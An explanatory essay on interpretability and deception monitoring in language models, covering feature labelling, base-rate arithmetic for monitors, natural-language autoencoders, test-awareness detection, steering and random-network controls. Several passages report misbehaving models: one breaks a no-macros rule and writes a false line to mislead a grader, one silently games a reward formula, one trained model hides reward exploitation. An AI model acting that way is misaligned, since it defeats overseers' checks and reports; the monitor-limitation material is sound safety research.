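To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, sort the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and look for what the top passages have in common. Dictionaries can hold millions of features, far too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system in which language models write the labels, and introduces five ways to score them. In a typical scoring test, someone who knows only the label tries to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

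The passages that activate a feature most strongly can be unrepresentative of the rest. Suppose a feature is strongly active in 100 passages, 95 of which contain lies, and weakly active in another 10,000, of which 500 contain lies. Anyone who reads only the top 100 will confidently label the feature "deception". Yet only 595 of the 10,100 passages that activate it, or about 6%, contain a lie. The others might be detective stories, poker advice or news about fraud.

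The word "deception" is also ambiguous. A model that summarizes *Othello* has to represent Iago's lies, and a feature that helps it do so could be correctly labelled "deception" even if it had no connection with the model's own honesty. To support a claim about the model's state, the label has to specify who is deceiving whom.

Searching a large dictionary can also produce false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares the search to testing thousands of hypotheses at once. If none of 65,536 features were related to deception, about 66 would still pass a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Researchers can guard against this as they did in the fusiform face area, by choosing features with one set of transcripts and measuring them with another. Independent transcripts don't solve every problem, because autoencoders find features with plausible labels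 even in networks with random weights.

### A unit whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a label can depend on the texts used to choose it. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model, and recorded the activations of the 768 units in its final layer.

The sentences that most activated unit 221 differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label for the unit.

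The team then asked how common this was. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the team chose them.

| How the team chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values of one unit | 20 of 25 |
| Highest values along a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| At random | 4 of 29 |

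On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns as often as units did, so a clear theme among a unit's top sentences is poor evidence that the model uses the unit for that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction has a meaning. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different cluster in each one. The annotators contributed too; one reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

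Some meanings were consistent across collections. For 915 words common to all four collections, the team tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's value rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of unit-word pairs passed this test, but only 1.9% passed in all four. That is still far above chance, because a random pair would pass in one collection about once in 60 tries and in all four about once in 13 million. The words that passed most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which are of little use to someone looking for deception.

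The collection of text used to label a feature biases the label, much as the choice of published experiments biases Neurosynth, where a region's best match depends on what researchers chose to study. The bias is easier to reduce in a language model, because adding fiction, computer code or legal documents to the collection takes little work, whereas filling a gap in the brain-imaging literature requires new experiments.

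Researchers still dispute whether better collections have solved the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argued that its results might escape the illusion, partly because it studied units that predict one particular next word and partly because each unit's top prompts came from at least two sources. Two sources are not many, given that unit 221 had a different meaning in each of three. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) responded to work by the company Goodfire, which had argued that single units are easier to interpret than most researchers assume. Goodfire found that most units had only one combination of context and function, and that removing the weakest 92% of activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%.

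testingthewaters accepted the work as careful but asked which texts it relied on, and suggested repeating it with gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. This is a reasonable request. A developer who monitors for deception is most interested in unusual situations, and a label based on ordinary text has had the least testing there.

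### From an active feature to a deceiving model

Even a good label leaves the question of what an active feature implies about a particular transcript. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active in 90% of transcripts in which the model deceives someone and in 2% of honest ones, and that one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 transcripts, the numbers would be:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
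|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The feature is active in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 45. That is about 20 times the factor for language in Poldrack's cube of Broca's area. But only one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, so just 90 of the 2,088 transcripts in which the feature is active are deceptive, a posterior probability of 4.3%.

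Even if the feature were active in every deceptive transcript, the posterior would rise only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms from 2% to 0.1% of honest transcripts would raise it to 47%. The prior matters just as much. In a laboratory test where half the transcripts are deceptive, 98% of the transcripts flagged by the original feature would be deceptive. A monitor can therefore do very well on a balanced test and still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where deception is rare.

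In a model, researchers can estimate all three quantities, though with very different amounts of effort.

Measuring **the hit rate** (90% in the example) requires transcripts that researchers know are deceptive from evidence other than the feature. They can instruct a model to lie, or train one to hide a goal, and then count how often the feature is active. Lies told on instruction may differ from those a model tells unprompted, so the measured rate may not apply to unprompted lies.

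**The false-alarm rate** (2%) is easier to estimate, because when deception is rare, almost all ordinary transcripts are honest. In the example, the feature is active in 2.09% of all transcripts, which is close to the true rate for honest ones. But very low rates require large samples. A researcher would need about 3,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The sample should also include difficult cases, such as stories about liars and questions about fraud.

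**The base rate** (one in 1,000) is the hardest to measure. Someone has to read randomly chosen transcripts and decide which are deceptive, and a sample of 1,000 would contain only one deceptive transcript on average. More than a third of samples that size would contain none. The rate will also differ between tasks, such as customer service and long programming tasks.

All these figures depend on how much of a transcript the monitor checks. Suppose a feature is active by mistake on 0.04% of tokens, independently for each token. A monitor that checks 50 tokens will flag 2% of honest transcripts, but one that checks 2,000 will flag 55%.

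Anthropic has published rates like these for a monitor of misuse by its customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the model Claude to assess the safety of the conversation after each of its responses, rather than reading the model's internal activity. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A flag therefore has a Bayes factor of 78, and if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of the flagged ones would be. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so it does not account for harmful conversations that both missed.

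### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

A narrower feature might give fewer false alarms, and larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features. For example, a model might represent fictional characters' lies and its own lies in two slightly different directions. A small dictionary may cover both with one "deceit" feature that points between them, which leaves some error. With more features available, the autoencoder can reduce this error by giving each kind of lie its own feature, which researchers call feature splitting. The sparsity penalty hardly changes, because only one of the two features is active at a time.

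Splitting a feature can make a monitor better or worse. Suppose the new feature for the model's own lies is active in 70% of deceptive transcripts and 0.1% of honest ones. With the same base rate of one in 1,000, a transcript in which the feature is active has a 41% probability of being deceptive, compared with 4.3% for the broader feature. A larger dictionary might replace this feature with ten narrower ones, for lies about code, money, medicine and so on, each active in 7% of deceptive transcripts. A developer who had found only one of the ten would miss 93% of deceptive transcripts.

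Splitting can also leave gaps in the broad feature. If "lies about money" already accounts for a passage, also activating "deceit" adds to the penalty and may reduce the error very little. Training may then keep "deceit" from activating on those passages. Its top examples would still support its label, but the feature would not activate on some passages that clearly fit it.

Dictionary size sets the resolution, as voxel size does in a scan, even though every unit is recorded exactly. Reconstruction error usually keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so it can't be used to choose the right size. Smaller voxels divide the same tissue more finely, but the features of a larger autoencoder trained from scratch need not be subdivisions of those of a smaller one.

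### Putting labels to the test

One way to test a feature's label is to try to activate the feature without the thing it is supposed to represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested candidate reasoning features, which were more active in texts containing reasoning than in other texts. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features.

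Their mathematical analysis suggests that this happens because reasoning varies a great deal from one text to the next, while the phrases that accompany it recur. An autoencoder that has to use few features will tend to keep the phrases and lose the variation. A feature that a few words can switch on is poor evidence that a model is reasoning, and a "deception" feature that responds to "secretly" or "don't tell anyone" would be poor evidence of deception for the same reason. The experiment does not prove that models lack features for reasoning, or that the candidate features never respond to it.

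Features also seem to add little accuracy in detecting deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers on either the raw activity of Gemma-2-27B or the features of a sparse autoencoder at the same layer. On most datasets, the features did about as well as the raw activity or slightly worse, though they improved some results in tests where deception overlapped with concerns about harm. The comparison covers only one layer of one model, but it suggests that the autoencoder preserved the information about deception without making it easier to detect.

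### Translating activity into text

A feature label is a fixed phrase, chosen before anyone looks at the transcript in question. Some newer methods instead train a language model to describe a particular piece of activity in words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that needs no questions. It uses two copies of the model under study:

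1. One copy receives the activity at a single token and writes a short description of it.
2. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activity.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close.

According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, researchers judge a description of a model's activity by how well the activity can be reconstructed from it, because they do not know what the activity encodes and so cannot check the description directly. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the original activity.

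A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. The descriptions often included false details, such as the name of a chronicle that a passage on Korean history never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check this only for claims about the input text, which can be compared with the text itself. Claims about the model's own state might be more or less reliable.

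Anthropic used the method to assess Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious cue. The team suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language. The descriptions suggested a hypothesis that the training data then confirmed, a use that Calzavarini and Cevolani call weak reverse inference.

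In another case, the model had to solve a sum with a software tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions included references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of features supported part of this account, showing that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. A researcher who went by the word "deception" alone might have concluded that the model had planned to mislead the user.

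In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the evidence for an intention to mislead was stronger. The model had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line of code stating that it had not. Descriptions of its internal activity referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader, but its written output contained no such reasoning. The line's statement was also false, so the conclusion did not rest on internal activity alone.

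### Detecting that a model has recognized a test

Anthropic has also used internal readings to detect when a model recognizes it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them without being safe. Fraser-Taliente's team took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript, generated a description for each token, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

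In ordinary programming sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, an estimated false-alarm rate of 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had detected the topic rather than the model's state. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, which makes a result slightly above 5% hard to interpret.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model takes a conversation to be a test, so the team checked whether the readings changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though several differences were too small to separate from noise. The readings also missed some obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model said it suspected a test more often than the readings indicated. The team advises using the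 readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

Researchers later tried to connect such readings to what the model did. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 used an investigator with access to internal readings and a judge that scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objected that the report gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. The objection is sound, because the judge's score is an interpretation of the readings. To find out whether a state influenced a choice, researchers have to change the state and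 see whether the choice changes.

### What steering adds

Steering makes such a change. Researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's activity and let it continue:

new activity = original activity + α × direction

α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the direction. In 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers steered the model's awareness of being tested, which makes it possible to check whether good behaviour depends on that awareness. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, cited this work in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an example of how interpretability can help with a practical safety problem.

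Fraser-Taliente's team built steering directions by editing descriptions of a model's activity. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed the rest to match. They then converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's activity. The edit changed the rhyme about half the time. This is modest support for the description, since adding activity associated with "mouse" might make that word more likely even if the model had planned nothing.

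A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit did not add a request for odd numbers, so the result is good evidence that this activity represented the reward and influenced the choice.

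Steering can therefore support what Weiskopf calls a functional inference, in which activity is taken as a sign of a process because it helps carry out that process. Using the activity to monitor a model also requires knowing how often it occurs with and without the process, which steering does not measure. For example, a direction might make a model lie whenever researchers amplify it and still be active in thousands of honest transcripts. Strong steering can also override a model's normal processing, just as a strong edit can override a fact at a layer that did not originally supply it. Steering a feature with a convincing label may also have no effect on behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary work on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will change behaviour.

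### Finding a hidden goal

An auditing exercise is a harder test of whether labels help predict behaviour. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favoured this. Fraser-Taliente's team gave an AI agent tools and asked it to find the underlying cause of the model's odd behaviour.

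Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help. They included one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the oddities. The team had trained the autoencoder on general text that did not discuss the invented flaws, so the concept may have been too rare to get a feature. Agents with text descriptions could find the common cause even without access to the training data, but they did not find significantly more of the individual oddities. Descriptions taken from a later layer mentioned particular oddities but not the common cause.

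Anthropic has since introduced another method, described by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which links patterns of activity to words that the model is ready to use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that an active pattern means the word is "on its mind", whether or not the model is saying it. A monitor therefore still faces the *Othello* problem, since "lie" may be active because the model is reading about a lie, considering one or telling one. The readings also contain errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the readings by discarding noisy sources and filtering out spurious words.

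### Internal readings in working monitors

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted from trying to explain models completely to more practical uses of these tools. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

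Translations of internal activity now inform monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) expresses similar caution about monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

An unreliable reading can still be useful for deciding which transcripts to examine more closely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, investigating agents and people. In the invented example, the "deception" feature reduces 100,000 transcripts to 2,088, of which 90 are deceptive. Suppose a reviewer examines only those 2,088 and, like the feature, flags 90% of deceptive transcripts and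 2% of honest ones. It would pass on 81 deceptive transcripts and about 40 honest ones, raising the posterior from 4.3% to 67%. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the reviewer wrongly flags the same detective stories and questions about fraud as the feature, it will pass on many more than 40 honest transcripts.

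## Analyses of a dead salmon and of untrained networks

Researchers have found features with plausible labels, and apparent knowledge of language, even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They often compare these findings to an fMRI scan of a dead salmon.

### Sixteen voxels in a salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a 3.8-pound salmon that "was not alive at the time of scanning". According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, the salmon had come from a fish market an hour earlier. The team showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest.

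For each of 8,064 voxels, the team then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels. Sixteen voxels met both criteria, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, about eight of 8,064 voxels would pass by chance. The team had smoothed the images, so false positives tend to come in clusters and their number varies widely from scan to scan. A count of 16 is therefore not surprising.

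Bennett's team repeated the analysis with two corrections for the number of tests. The first controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive in the image. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the probability at 5%, a voxel in the salmon would need a p-value below 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels share noise, so the team used a method that allows for the smoothness of the image. The second correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Neither correction left any active voxels, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

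Most researchers were already making such corrections. In a 2010 article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues reported that 74% of the relevant 2008 studies in *NeuroImage* had done so, as had 60 to 75% in four other journals. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had. Many of the others relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, the combination that had found activity in the salmon. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correction.

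The salmon analysis and reverse inference go wrong at different steps. The salmon had no brain activity, and a proper statistical test removes the apparent activity. In reverse inference, the activity is real but the researcher misinterprets it. The voters described in the newspaper column may well have had an active anterior cingulate by the strictest statistical standard, but that would not have shown that they were torn about Hillary Clinton.

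### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argued that research on neural networks needs a similar warning. They gave random weights to BERT, the language model in which Bolukbasi's team had found a unit whose meaning changed with the dataset. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activity over the tokens of each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most, correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance, even for sentences it had not been trained on.

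A probe can succeed here because random weights give each word an arbitrary list of numbers but keep that list much the same wherever the word appears. Suppose a layer has two units, and "wonderful" produces the values 2 and 1, while "awful" produces 1 and 2. A probe that subtracts the second unit from the first gets 1 for "wonderful" and −1 for "awful". The network only keeps the words distinguishable, and the probe learns from labelled reviews which ones express praise.

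The salmon's voxels held no information about the photographs, and a second scan would probably have "activated" different ones. The random network, by contrast, does hold information about the reviews, because they were its input, so the probe should succeed again on new reviews. Correcting for the number of tests will not remove this result, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

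### A hundred random networks as a control

To guard against this mistake, Méloux and colleagues run the same analysis on the trained network and on many copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05. The team applied the test to three kinds of information that probes appear to find:

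| Information | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better, and by much less |
| Coordinates of places, in Pythia-160M | Every layer is much better | The final layers are better |

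BERT's training may still have added something, despite the sentiment result. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and might have been significant with a larger sample than the team's 1,000 sentences.

For the coordinates, the team randomized the processing layers but kept the model's learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings, which came from training. The result of the control thus depends on which parts of a network researchers randomize.

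### Probes and brain decoders

Linear probes are the same kind of tool as the decoders that neuroscientists apply to voxels. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes this comparison and quotes a warning by Kriegeskorte and a colleague that decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". Kamitani and Tong restricted their decoder to weighted sums so that it could not compute the orientation of lines itself. The film reviews show that this precaution is sometimes not enough, because a weighted sum of words already contains a good deal of information about sentiment.

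Researchers who study artificial neural networks have better controls than those who study brains, because nobody can scramble the connections in a person's brain, leave its anatomy intact and repeat the scan. Roth's team, for example, could remove orientation preferences only in a computer model of the visual cortex.

Different controls catch different errors. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to tell which of ten emotions a text described:

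| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Weighted word counts, without a network | 54.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between texts and emotions. This can expose a result that comes from chance or a faulty test, as with the salmon, but not one that comes from the words themselves. Layer 11 seems to contribute 53 percentage points when compared with shuffled labels, but it contributes nine when compared with word counts.

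### Labelled features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a sum of a few features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and copies of them with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and tested the labels on new passages.

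In many settings, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in larger models. The scores fell almost to chance only when the team gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared. A network with random weights still responds consistently to the same word, which is apparently enough to produce features that are easy to label.

Random layers can preserve such structure because multiplying by random weights changes the features' directions but not which features are active. If the activity entering a layer is x = Dz, where z lists the few active features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. Real layers also include steps other than multiplication, but in Heap's small simulations the structure survived these too and sometimes became stronger.

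Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label, because "activates on this word" predicts their behaviour almost perfectly. The thread also quotes a similar test that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a small model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average label score is poor evidence that the features reflect anything the network learned, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

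Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Labels for the partly randomized autoencoder's features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one, and the features were about as useful for changing the model's answers (0.73 compared with 0.72). In one version, the feature directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. This left considerable room for learning, because a direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature unrelated to its starting point.

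The team's test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because they built the activity from 3,200 known features. Three of four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent ones, while the fourth type recovered 43%.

### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues attribute failures like these to four causes.

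**Estimation error** means that the data are too few or too noisy, so a new sample could give a different answer, as with the dead salmon. More data or a better statistical test reduces it.

**Misspecification** means that none of the explanations under consideration fits well. Suppose a property is present when exactly one of two units is active. Even the best linear probe, which classifies by a weighted sum of the two, gets one of the four combinations wrong, however much data it has. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe shows only that a property is not linearly decodable where researchers looked.

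**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In Méloux's example, units A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output. A researcher looking for the part that produces the behaviour could name A, B or both, and preferring the smallest explanation would still leave a tie between A and B. In this example, further interventions can rule out each unit as the whole explanation. When the input is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which rules out B, and forcing B to 1 rules out A in the same way.

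**A mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when researchers measure one thing and report another. For example, the probe on random BERT measured whether sentiment can be predicted from the network's activity, not whether the network had learned about sentiment.

Reverse inference fits best under this last heading, although Méloux and colleagues mention it only as a problem in neuroscience and do not assign it to a category. A contrast gives evidence about P(activity | process), but reverse inference makes a claim about P(process | activity), and scanning more people does not turn one into the other. Some cases also involve non-identifiability. In Greene's hard dilemmas, for example, the same activity could reflect conflict or error checking.

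### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Non-identifiability can be severe even in a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

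They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that might carry out each algorithm's intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, the team changed the units' values and checked whether the output changed as expected under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so interventions did not show which algorithm the network used, although they had settled the example with units A and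 B.

These counts probably overstate the number of truly different explanations, since some circuits may differ by only one superfluous connection. XOR also has only four input combinations, which rule out few candidates. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

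Nobody can count every circuit in a large language model, so it is unknown how far the result extends. It matters less to engineers who want to predict or control a network, because they can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But a researcher who says that XOR is computed in one particular circuit needs a reason to prefer it to the other 84.

### What the control can show

Random networks preserve real structure from their inputs, so a positive result in one may be true. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues acknowledge that the BERT layers that failed their test for parts of speech may still contain that information, much of which is already available in the token embeddings. The random-network control measures what training added. This matters for claims about what a network has learned to compute, but it matters less to a developer who only needs a probe that works.

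A method can also do poorly on this control because of how its results are analyzed. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that maps of the pixels behind an image classifier's decision looked similar for trained and random networks. *A Note about* (2018), a reply, attributed the similarity to ignoring whether a pixel counted for or against the decision and to including pixels whose score was zero by design. After both were corrected, one widely used method's maps for trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

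Méloux and colleagues call passing the control "a very low bar". A trained network that beats its random copies has learned something relevant, but the network may not use that information, and researchers may have mislabeled it. A feature labeled "deception" that is mostly active for detective stories and poker advice would probably pass easily, since a random network is unlikely to group such texts together.
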